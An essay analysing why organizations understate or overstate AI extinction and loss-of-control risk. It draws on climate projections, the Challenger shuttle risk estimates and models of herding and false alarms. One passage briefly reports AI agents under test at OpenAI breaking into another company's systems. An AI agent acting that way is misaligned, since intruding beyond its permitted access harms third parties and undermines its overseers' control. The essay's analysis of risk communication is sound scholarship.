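# Institutional reticence and candor in communicating AI risk

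## What institutional reticence is and how it can be recognized

Institutional reticence is an organization's tendency to say less about a danger in public, or to say it more weakly, than its informed members believe. The term extends "scientific reticence", which the climate scientist James Hansen used in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) for researchers' reluctance to speak publicly about a serious threat before the evidence is conclusive. Institutional reticence matters for artificial intelligence because some prominent researchers warn in their own names of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, while the organizations that employ or consult them often write about the same danger in milder terms.

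Geoffrey Hinton, whose early work underlies today's AI models, has put the chance "that these things will take over" at 10% to 20%, in remarks published in Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He is also a senior adviser to a review of AI research that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. The review's latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), calls the same danger "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with little or no prospect of regaining it. According to the report, expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention. The summary of that section gives no figure for either view.

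The contrast between the official sentence and Hinton's raises the suspicion of reticence but does not establish it. Hinton was an adviser, not an author, and he called his 10% to 20% a "wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects other people's guesses, which run from 99.99% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy) down to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field). For a group whose job is to summarize that spread, "varies greatly" is about as accurate a description as they could write.

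### Candor, hedging and distortion

Candor means stating what one believes about a danger, including how likely and how serious one thinks it is, so as not to mislead the listener. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors distinguish likelihood from severity in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), arguing that an improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if its consequences are bad enough. Someone omits one of the two by saying that AI "could kill everyone" without saying how likely that is, or by calling the event unlikely without saying what it would do.

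A candid statement need not sound alarmed, or even confident. LeCun's dismissal is candid if he believes it. An interviewer for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* asked Bengio whether researchers would solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) before AI becomes transformative. Bengio, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, answered, "I really don't know."

Hedging is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may", "some experts believe" or "under certain conditions". A hedge is misleading when it doesn't match the writer's actual uncertainty, but readers can't tell from the wording alone whether it does. For example, a researcher who has no idea how likely a catastrophe is can honestly write that it "cannot be ruled out", but the same sentence is misleading if the researcher privately thinks the odds are about even.

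Reticence is harder to recognize when a report has many authors. Suppose five of a report's ten authors put some risk at 1% and the other five put it at 30%. "Estimates range from 1% to 30%" would be accurate. "A moderate risk" would roughly describe the average, 15.5%, which none of the ten believes. "Experts disagree" would be true but would give the reader almost no information.

Distortion is a gap between what a speaker believes and what a reasonable reader takes from their statement. The gap can run in either direction, and people in the AI debate allege both. In the arguments that *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts, six speakers accuse researchers and institutions of self-censorship, denial or motivated thinking about unsettling risks, while two attribute the public's fear of AI to fiction and culture. Withholding information doesn't always distort, though. *AI Experts on Catastrophe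 Scenarios*, a page accompanying the campaigning book *If Anyone Builds It*, objects to giving any single probability of doom because one number hides whether the speaker thinks people can't prevent a catastrophe or just thinks they won't. Since the page explains why it gives no number, the reader knows what is missing.

### The institutions concerned

Four kinds of organization produce most of the statements about AI risk discussed here. International scientific assessments summarize research for governments. Their model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The equivalents for AI are the *International AI Safety Report* and, more recently, a UN panel of 40 experts. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable models and publish their own accounts of the dangers. Think tanks do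 research and advise policymakers. Campaign groups try to change public opinion or the law, and bluntness may be part of their purpose.

These organizations differ in who signs a text and who can block it. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, and no UN office reviews or approves their findings. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the safety report, but according to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the supporting governments. A company has owners, customers and lawyers to consider when it publishes.

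The same person can also hold roles in several organizations. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that designs safer AI. A company's staff can also speak for themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that some Anthropic staff endorsed a departing colleague's warning in September 2026.

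### From a private estimate to a published sentence

Several decisions come between a researcher's belief and an official sentence. Most are made for ordinary reasons, and part of what the researcher believes can be left out at each one.

The private estimate may itself be inaccurate. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, argue from climate research that scientists' caution can shape their findings as well as how they describe them to the public. An author could then honestly report an estimate that professional habit had already lowered. Habits of thought in a community preoccupied with catastrophe could presumably raise an estimate in the same way.

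Reticence also affects the choice of topic, typically through omission. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the safety report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the previous edition had covered. The UN panel's remit excludes military AI. Neither body recommends policies. Readers can't infer from these gaps what the members think of autonomous weapons or a pause in development.

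Bengio's talk *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects* (2024) shows what such a remit leaves out by setting each "report conclusion" beside a "personal conclusion". The report found that the timeline is uncertain and that dangerous AI could come soon. Bengio personally added that governments should apply the precautionary principle and agree internationally on risk thresholds. Most of what the report lacks here is advice, since the two conclusions are fairly close on the danger itself.

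An evidence threshold then determines which beliefs count as findings, and probabilities tend to be left out at this stage. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that little research had assessed the risk of losing control, and that expert opinion could offer guidance but "cannot replace research". This rule is defensible because it stops a committee from presenting hunches as results. But it also means that an unprecedented danger, which is bound to have few studies behind it, gets weaker official language than a well-studied danger that the same experts consider less likely.

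Drafters lose information by using vague words and weak verbs. In the standard example, American intelligence analysts judged in March 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he took this to mean a chance of about 65%. The members of the board that oversaw such estimates had agreed on the phrase, but when Kent asked them what it meant, they gave figures from 20% to 80%, according to an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin quoted in Collins (2018), *How likely is "likely"?* Weak verbs cause a similar problem less visibly. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey for the CIA, lists "may", "could" and "we believe" among expressions that convey probability indirectly. Wark found general agreement on the meaning of "probable"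 but much disagreement about other expressions.

A subtler form of reticence is to attribute a concern to others without stating one's own view. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* said that "some experts give credence" to outcomes as severe as human extinction. This reports only what those experts believe. A month later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and co-authors, also attributed the possibility of extinction to others, "a large number of AI researchers". But it also stated directly that, if companies build the human-level AI that several of them envision, there are "difficult-to-dismiss scenarios" in which humanity's whole future could be in peril.

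Wording also changes between editions. The 2025 summary of expert views on loss of control included the words "some consider it likely to occur". The strongest view in the corresponding 2026 summary is that such scenarios are "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". Expert opinion may have changed, an editor may have wanted a shorter sentence, or someone may have preferred a milder one, and readers can't tell which from the two texts alone.

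Before a report is published, people with other responsibilities review it. Drafts of the 2026 safety report went to outside specialists, then to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, to the senior advisers, and to civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers took up comments "where appropriate". Inside a company, a lawyer may ask whether a sentence admits liability, and communications staff may ask how it will look as a headline. Each request can be reasonable, but together they can remove urgency, so that the published text has the right facts in a tone that suggests nobody is worried.

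An organization's last decision is whether to release its view, and it may decide not to. *Unmitigated?* (2026) estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies, and 32% of the largest 100, publicly acknowledge no AI risks. This silence alone is not evidence of reticence, since many of these companies may have no considered view to withhold and others may have voiced one elsewhere. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) points out that organizations with ties to policymakers can use working groups and expert committees, so they have less need to speak in public.

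Statements can also be distorted after release, and personal statements are no safer than official ones. A 2023 BBC headline described Bengio as feeling "lost" over a life's work, but in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denies ever having said this. The headline of RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) quotes three words from a longer remark in which Bengio was saying that companies have a reason to complain that they are losing control.

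### Three tests of distortion

Researchers can compare a statement with later events, with its authors' private beliefs, or with what readers understood. Each comparison tests something different, so a statement can pass one and fail another.

NASA management's official estimate of shuttle risk shows how institutional reticence can be recognized. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Management's figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

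That figure became much less credible when Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% if the engineers were right and about 0.025% if management was right, so a loss was almost 900 times as likely on the engineers' estimate. Comparing estimates with events works well where events repeat, or where a forecast concerns something measurable such as sea level.

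Comparing forecasts with outcomes works badly for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose one expert gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance by some date, another gives it 1%, and the date passes without one. The first expert gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. If the catastrophe is extinction and it does happen, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. The comparison also cannot separate reticence from honest error, since forecasters may sincerely believe a forecast that proves too mild.

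Comparing a statement with private beliefs gets closer to the definition of reticence, but the result depends on whose beliefs are used. Feynman allowed that the managers may have "sincerely believed" their own number, having failed to communicate with their engineers. If so, the official figure matched the managers' beliefs but differed from the engineers' by a factor of a thousand. The definition therefore refers to an organization's informed members and not just to whoever signs the statement. Even then, the comparison will miss any bias that the informed members share.

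Private beliefs are also hard to observe. Surveys and interviews are only indirect evidence of them, because people round their estimates, posture and change their minds. Statements made at different times are especially hard to compare. Bengio's warnings of September 2026 sound darker than the safety report of February 2026, but beliefs may have changed after July, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

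A fairer comparison, using texts from the same weeks, shows that official status does not by itself make a text mild. In mid-September Bengio told AFP that one extreme outcome "could be the destruction of humanity". Days later the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. But Bengio's reported remarks contained no probability either, and the panel also used alarming language. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), said that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling".

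A speaker can be candid and still leave listeners with a belief different from the speaker's own, which is distortion under the definition above. Inside an AI laboratory, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would the odds of a plane crash, a risk no passenger would accept. Detecting this kind of distortion requires asking readers what they understood, which few researchers have done for AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed an audience at Harvard, notes that little work has measured how people revise their views when they hear arguments about existential risk.

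A statement can be easy to understand without being candid or true. NASA management put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000, a figure anyone could understand. Feynman thought the most serious consequence of management's confidence was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to board a dangerous machine as though it were an airliner.

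## Why an organization might say less, or more, than its members believe

An organization can understate or exaggerate a danger without any of its members lying. Economists, political scientists and weather forecasters have described several ways this can happen. Their theories differ on which dangers an organization will play down and what would make it speak up.

### Unequal blame

Suppose an organization must either warn of a danger or stay silent. It loses F from a false alarm and M from a missed danger. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected loss is (1 − p)F from warning and pM from silence. The organization therefore does better to warn when p is greater than F/(F + M).

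Suppose critics punish a false alarm nine times as harshly as a missed danger, so that F = 9 and M = 1. The organization should then warn only when the risk is above 90%. The harm to society may follow a very different ratio. If an unannounced disaster does 99 times as much harm as a needless warning, society should want a warning whenever the risk is above 1%. A 10% risk falls between the two thresholds, so even if everyone in the organization sincerely agreed on that figure, the organization would have a reason to say nothing when society should want a warning.

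*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies a similar calculation, used by weather forecasters, to Aesop's fable. Each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work worth $10 each, or $60 in all. A wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in all. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though as many as 90% of his alarms could be false.

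Warning services don't always write down the losses they weigh when deciding whether to warn. *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues) examined a tool that the UK Met Office used to suggest severe weather warnings, and found that its rule assigned no explicit loss to a false alarm. The paper points out that the stakes differ for the forecaster who issues a warning and the householder who receives it, and that not warning is also a decision. If a service doesn't state the losses, outsiders can't tell whose interests its threshold for warning serves.

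The gap between 1% and 90% depends on invented figures that people who think AI risk is exaggerated could reasonably dispute. If a false alarm led governments to halt valuable medical research, the harm to society might be 30 for the false alarm and 70 for the missed danger. A 10% risk would then be well below the 30% threshold.

Blame can also push an organization to warn too early. An agency that has just failed to foresee a disaster may dread missing another, say, 999 times as much as raising a false alarm. It would then warn of any risk above 0.1%, even if society wanted warnings only above 1%. After an extinction, however, nobody would be left to blame the organization for its silence, so if fear of blame were its only motive, it would never warn of that risk.

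### What five authors can all sign

A committee can produce a weak statement even if none of its members fear blame. Suppose five authors estimate a risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, which gives a median of 10% and a mean of 17.2%. Each author will sign only a statement they believe, so the number of signatures depends on the figure it gives and whether that figure is a minimum or a maximum.

| Figure | Authors who can sign "the risk is at least this" | Authors who can sign "the risk is at most this" |
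|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1 |
| 5% | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |

Consider a committee whose five members put a risk at between 1% and 50%, with a median of 10%, and who must all sign whatever it publishes. The strongest warning they can all sign is that the risk is "at least 1%", a tenth of the median, because the least worried member would reject a higher figure. The strongest reassurance they can all sign is "at most 50%", five times the median, because the most worried member would reject a lower one. Requiring unanimity makes both statements vague, but it understates the danger only when the committee is issuing a warning.

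Larger committees tend to write vaguer statements. A sixth author who put the risk at 0.1% would lower the group's minimum estimate to that figure, and adding more authors could not raise it. The author at 10% could also move to 40% without altering either of the unanimous sentences, so unchanged wording is weak evidence that opinions have not changed.

The committee could preserve more information by using majority vote. It could then adopt both "at least 10%" and "at most 10%", which together give the median estimate. It could also keep the unanimity rule and write, "Our estimates are 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%." All five members could sign that because it doesn't require them to agree about the risk.

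### Copying colleagues and hiding disagreement

People often adjust what they report to match what others have already said. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed why a manager who cares about their reputation might copy another manager's investment decision and ignore substantial private information. Economists call this reputational herding.

A numerical example shows how concern for reputation could suppress a warning. Two analysts must report, one after the other, whether a danger is real. Both initially think there is a 40% chance that it is. Each then examines separate evidence, which indicates the right answer 70% of the time, and each wants to look like a good forecaster once the truth is known.

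The first analyst sees reassuring evidence and reports no danger. The second sees alarming evidence, which on its own would have raised their estimate of the probability of danger from 40% to about 61% and led them to report danger. But the first analyst's report cancels out this evidence, leaving the estimate at 40%. Since "no danger" is still more likely to be correct, the second analyst reports it to protect their reputation. A third colleague now hears two reassuring reports and cannot tell that half of the evidence was alarming.

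Scharfstein and Stein believed that this copying happens only if good forecasters make some of the same mistakes, so that dissent looks like a sign of poor ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that shared mistakes are necessary only in a special case of the model, so the theory applies more widely than Scharfstein and Stein thought. In the example above, for instance, the two analysts' evidence is independent.

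Society should want a warning once the probability of danger reaches 1%, because a missed danger does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. The second analyst stays silent at 40% because the analyst's reputation depends on being right, not on how much damage an error does. Herding can also spread alarm. If both analysts had started at 60%, an alarming first report would have led the second to report danger despite reassuring evidence.

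People also copy each other because they are persuaded. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) calls this an informational cascade and describes a chain of acquaintances who come to believe that a waste dump is dangerous, each mainly because the previous ones seem to believe it. The whole group may be wrong, but nobody is hiding anything, so a confidential survey would find the same opinions they express in public. If people are instead herding to protect their reputations, the survey should find more doubt and disagreement than they express in public.

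Preference falsification is a more direct form of concealment. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses the term for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. He developed the theory to explain why revolutions surprise so many people. For example, a CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fell.

In Kuran's model, each person weighs the social rewards of a public position against the discomfort of contradicting their private view. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because one person makes almost no difference. The rewards for joining the opposition increase as it grows, so each person has a point at which speaking out becomes worthwhile.

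Suppose ten researchers at a company are worried. The first will speak once one other person has spoken, the second once two have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten stay silent, and an observer would conclude that nobody is worried. If an eleventh person then speaks for any reason, the first researcher follows, then the second, until all ten have spoken, even though nobody's beliefs have changed and no new evidence about the danger has appeared.

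But a sudden wave of warnings would not prove that everyone who joined it had been worried all along. Many of the Shah's supporters also changed sides as his fall came to seem more likely. Similarly, some researchers who privately doubted the danger might join the ten worried ones once doubt became unpopular.

Kuran and Sunstein extend the theory from what people say they want to what they say they know, and call this knowledge falsification. Their main example is of exaggeration at Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State contaminated by chemical waste, where officials could have endorsed reports of a huge threat while knowing of data that cast doubt on them. They also imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to skeptical advisers, then exaggerates it to reporters eager for a story. Social pressure thus pushes people toward saying what their audience wants to hear. Employees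 of an AI company might feel pressure to sound calm about risk, while members of a campaign group might seem disloyal if they did.

### A high standard of proof

Scientists' rules of evidence can keep them from publishing a belief even when their colleagues would welcome it. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which ignores rumors about a defendant's whereabouts even though rumors contain some information. Science likewise excludes some evidence that a perfectly rational individual would use. This lets people who start from different assumptions agree on a set of facts without having to trust one another's judgment or motives.

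Reticence can delay recognition of a risk. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus on global warming. Norms such as restraint and dispassion, which Keynyn Brysse and colleagues have discussed in relation to climate science, could lengthen such delays.

Anyone who waits for 95% certainty before warning is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That standard could suit a journal, where a false result may mislead years of later work and researchers can find a missed one in a later study, but it is a poor rule for a danger that grows while people wait.

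AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. The evaluation group METR ran a randomized trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment failed because participants left or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI.

Planned Obsolescence nevertheless defends strict standards of evidence for policy, because looser ones would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to thoughtful AI regulation. The post also says that, applied to AI, the same standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed." Its proposed solution is to gather evidence faster, since AI systems now misbehave in public often enough to give researchers plenty to study.

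A high standard of proof restricts reassurance as well as warning. A panel that cannot prove that AI will cause a catastrophe usually cannot prove that it won't, and a strict panel should assert neither. But readers may take "no conclusive evidence of danger" to mean that the danger is small. Oreskes and Lewandowsky argue that scientists should aim to be accurate, rather than conservative or adventurous, which rules out treating the milder statement as the safe default.

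Some researchers give so little weight to abstract arguments about future AI that they have no settled estimate of the probability of extinction. They might write down a number if asked in a survey, but leaving it out of a report would not make them reticent, because they would not be concealing a settled belief.

### Rewards for alarm

An organization may also benefit from the attention or donations that a warning brings, whether or not the danger is real. If this benefit is B, the organization's threshold falls to (F − B)/(F + M). For the organization with F = 9 and M = 1, a benefit of 5 lowers the threshold from 90% to 40%. With a benefit above 9, the organization would gain from warning of a danger it considered imaginary.

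A campaign group could gain from overstating AI risk if donors give more when a catastrophe seems close. An AI company could attract customers, because a warning that its technology might one day overpower humanity also makes its product sound very capable. An established company might also hope that frightened legislators will require licenses that its smaller competitors can't afford. These motives don't show that a company is exaggerating, since one that sincerely believed in the danger might issue the same warning and support the same law.

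The same company may have reason to exaggerate one danger and understate another. Warning of a vast future danger can make its product seem powerful, while admitting a specific defect in a model already on sale can invite lawsuits. Anyone who looked only at its statements about one kind of danger would get a misleading picture of its candor.

Publicity can distort predictions even among people who agree completely. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) modelled economic forecasters whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for publicity. Forecasters whose prediction comes true split the publicity, so one who repeats the consensus will often be right but will share the credit with many others.

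In the extreme case, forecasters care only about publicity. Suppose 100 of them all believe that a crisis has a 10% chance. The model implies that 10 will predict the crisis and 90 will predict that it won't happen. Each of the 10 has a 10% chance of getting a tenth of the publicity, and each of the 90 has a 90% chance of getting a ninetieth of it. Both predictions bring the same expected publicity, so nobody gains by switching. An outsider would see sharp disagreement, even though all 100 forecasters hold the same belief.

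Laster and colleagues tested the theory on 20 years of forecasts of US economic growth. Forecasters at banks and industrial corporations, which have good reason to value accuracy, tended to stay closest to the consensus, while independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, tended to stray furthest from it. The result applies only partly to AI. Economic forecasters learn within about a year who was right, but someone who predicts an AI catastrophe without giving a date can attract attention for years without the prediction ever being tested. In the model, forecasters also gain as much from unusual optimism as from unusual pessimism.

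Employers' interests can affect forecasts more directly. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Ito, which found that forecasters tended to predict exchange rates that would benefit their employers. Ito could not tell whether they did this deliberately or believed their forecasts.

Kuran and Sunstein argue that news outlets seeking a larger audience generally emphasize danger over safety. Heavy coverage makes a danger seem more probable because people judge its likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein call those who exploit this process "availability entrepreneurs." For example, corporations publicize huge damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits, and environmental groups point to disasters such as Chernobyl to support tighter regulation.

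Kuran and Sunstein do not treat all such campaigns as dishonest or harmful, since the motives may be altruistic and the campaigns often do good by drawing attention to long-neglected problems. Listeners also take a speaker's interests into account. When a chemical industry spokesperson denies that a site is contaminated, some people become more suspicious. By the same reasoning, a company's warning about its own product may be unusually believable, at least to people who don't suspect it of advertising.

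### Credibility and false alarms

Defenders of restraint argue that an organization can do the most good by saving its credibility for the most important warnings. If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, an organization may save more lives by not mentioning some real but modest risks. Unlike fear of blame, this reason for restraint applies even to an organization that cares only about the public.

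Roulston and Smith modeled this argument. They assumed that people comply more often when the forecaster sets a higher threshold for warning, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms. In the simplest version, all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common and the compliance rate equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 10% gets 10% compliance.

If protective action costs almost nothing, the standard formula sets the warning threshold near zero. In this model, however, the best threshold is about 58%. A 10% threshold would prevent only about 10% of the expected losses, because most people would ignore the warnings, while a 58% threshold would prevent about 38%. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather.

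Raising the threshold for warnings helps less when confident forecasts are rare. Roulston and Smith found that it reduced expected costs by less than 5% when the event was rare and the public was very intolerant of false alarms. Such a public responds only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters of rare events can hardly ever issue. Restraint helps most when the public is moderately intolerant of false alarms and high-probability forecasts are frequent. An unprecedented AI catastrophe seems closer to the case where restraint helps little, although nobody has measured how past false alarms affect the public's compliance with AI warnings.

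The model also assumes that only false alarms damage credibility. But an organization that stays silent before a disaster may also lose the public's trust, and a false alarm may do little harm if people understand why it happened. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) reports that a single false alarm usually does not reduce response to a later warning when people understand its cause, though repeated false alarms are different.

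An organization can also protect its credibility by stating a probability. Roulston and Smith argue that a forecaster who issues only probabilities need not guess how listeners will react or what they stand to lose. Listeners with different stakes can each decide how high the probability must be before they act. An organization that reported a 10% risk as 10% would not be predicting a catastrophe or dismissing one.

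But listeners may not accept the distinction. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, although his estimate implied a 95% chance of no wolf. Only a long record of warnings could have shown whether a wolf came after roughly one warning in 20, and no such record can exist for a danger that can occur only once.

Staying quiet to preserve credibility also makes sense only if there will be a later chance to use it. A weather service issues warnings every year, so it can reasonably stay silent about a doubtful storm in order to be believed about a severe one. An organization worried about AI might similarly decide not to warn about a weak early model if it expected clearer evidence before any catastrophe. If a catastrophe could happen without clearer evidence first, an organization that waited might never use the credibility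 it had preserved.

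## Whether climate scientists' past projections were too mild

Climate science has the best record for testing whether expert bodies understate danger. Researchers have published numerical projections of global warming since 1970, and the IPCC has done so since 1990, so we can compare the early ones with what happened. If scientific caution pushes official projections down, measurements should come out above them more often than below. Temperature measurements did not follow this pattern, but sea level measurements were mostly above the projections until the mid-2000s, partly because the ice sheets shrank faster than scientists had projected.

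### Hansen's case for reticence

James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, had asserted that sea level would probably rise by more than a meter this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. When car manufacturers sued California's air regulator, their lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed, and he could not immediately do so. Yet Hansen recalled in 2007 that, in conversations and emails, the relevant scientists had seemed deeply concerned about the ice sheets.

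He blamed their silence on several pressures. Success in science depends on skepticism, and journals more readily accept papers with modest claims and many caveats. Researchers also worry more about "crying wolf" than about "fiddling while Rome burns", because a false alarm would embarrass them soon, while the harm from a missed danger comes later.

Hansen suspected a "John Mercer effect", in which money and reputation also discouraged scientists from warning of danger. In a 1978 paper, Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several meters. It seemed to Hansen that scientists who called the paper alarmist gained authority, and that those who played down the danger did better at getting research funding. He said he could vouch for the effect from his own experience. After his group published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of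 burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund the group's research and criticized the paper at a workshop.

His best evidence of a gap between private and public views came from a 1989 article in Science, "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Hansen had told Congress that human activity was already warming the world. Scientists at a conference told the magazine's reporter that most of those present would say in a secret ballot that the warming was probably there. They were bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

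This evidence is anecdotal, and Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that scientists were reticent about ice sheets. He thought the IPCC's caution was probably necessary in a document that most of the world's governments had to accept. He did not ask the IPCC to be bolder, but he wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to supplement that document with a report in plain language.

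To show what the official projections might be missing, Hansen supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount would double every decade. They would then add 256 cm in the decade ending in 2095, bringing the total since 2005 to 511 cm. At a constant 1 cm per decade, the total would be 9 cm. Hansen said he could not prove that ten years was the right doubling time, but he was confident that it gave a far better estimate than a constant rate.

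### Measured ice loss since 2007

Satellite measurements now cover the first two decades of Hansen's curve. *Mass balance of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets* (Otosaka, Shepherd and colleagues, 2023) combines 50 satellite-based estimates. Adding its figures for the two ice sheets gives an average loss of 242 billion tonnes a year in 2002–2006, 410 billion in 2007–2011, 363 billion in 2012–2016 and 372 billion in 2017–2020. About 360 billion tonnes of ice raises the sea by a millimeter, so the ice sheets contributed almost exactly the 1 cm that Hansen assumed for 2005 to 2015.

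The doubling, which would have required losses of about 720 billion tonnes a year, did not happen in the next decade. *Antarctica Ice Mass Loss Since 2002 From Satellite Time Variable Gravity Missions* (Velicogna, 2025) reports average losses of 251 billion tonnes a year from Greenland and 101 billion from Antarctica between 2002 and 2025, with "negligible acceleration" in either. NASA's *GRACE and GRACE-FO polar ice mass loss* (2024) gives somewhat higher averages, 264 and 135 billion tonnes, but these still amount to only a little over 1 cm of sea level rise per decade. In 2025 Greenland lost 139 billion tonnes, well below its average, according to CPOM (2026), a British polar research center.

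Hansen's extrapolation seemed reasonable when he made it. The ice sheets lost 105 billion tonnes a year in 1992–1996, and the rate more than doubled in a decade. It rose further in the years just after his paper.

Two decades is too short a record to settle what will happen by 2095, especially since weather can hide changes in the ice. Velicogna attributes Greenland's slowdown to a run of colder summers and a recent pause in Antarctic losses to extra snowfall. Meanwhile, the glaciers of the Amundsen Sea, the part of West Antarctica that most worries glaciologists, lost an average of 124 billion tonnes a year because they were flowing faster. But if the doubling began only now, the ice sheets would add about 2.6 meters to sea level by 2095, half of Hansen's original figure.

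The glaciologists who worried in private may therefore have been both reticent and too pessimistic, at least about the early decades. In that case, more candor would have given the public a better understanding of their views but a less accurate forecast of ice loss.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Hansen's explanation doesn't show why projections would be too mild, because scientists who fear being wrong should fear errors in both directions. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Climate change prediction* that scientists particularly fear predicting too much. They hypothesized that scientific norms lead researchers to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama".

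They began with other researchers' comparisons of projections and outcomes. The IPCC's 2001 report implied that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year up to 2006, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any of the models in the 2007 report had simulated. The IPCC also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, which could only make its projections too low. Temperature rose about as projected, though in the upper part of the 2001 report's range.

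Some projections were too high. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. Its 2007 claims about hurricanes were slightly more forceful than those of an expert panel that reviewed the subject in 2010. Brysse and colleagues reported both cases, but concluded that recent assessments had either been about right or underestimated change.

The reviews that Brysse and colleagues relied on provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Several examined the same satellite record of sea level over nearly the same years, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that the data in two of them overlapped substantially. If chance or a single modeling error made the sea-level projections too low, every review of that period would find the same shortfall.

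Their first detailed case shows how critics punish scientists for raising the alarm. After finding very high levels of a chlorine compound in the stratosphere, NASA scientists warned in February 1992 that an ozone hole like Antarctica's could open over the Arctic that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected, so the clouds needed for the key chemical reactions did not form and no hole opened. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011 an Arctic hole did open, comparable to those over Antarctica in some years.

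Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack by environmentalists on scientists for not being dramatic enough. This supports the theory that false alarms attract more blame than missed dangers. But the episode began when government scientists made a dramatic prediction in public, so it is better evidence that scientists are penalized for raising alarms than that they forecast timidly.

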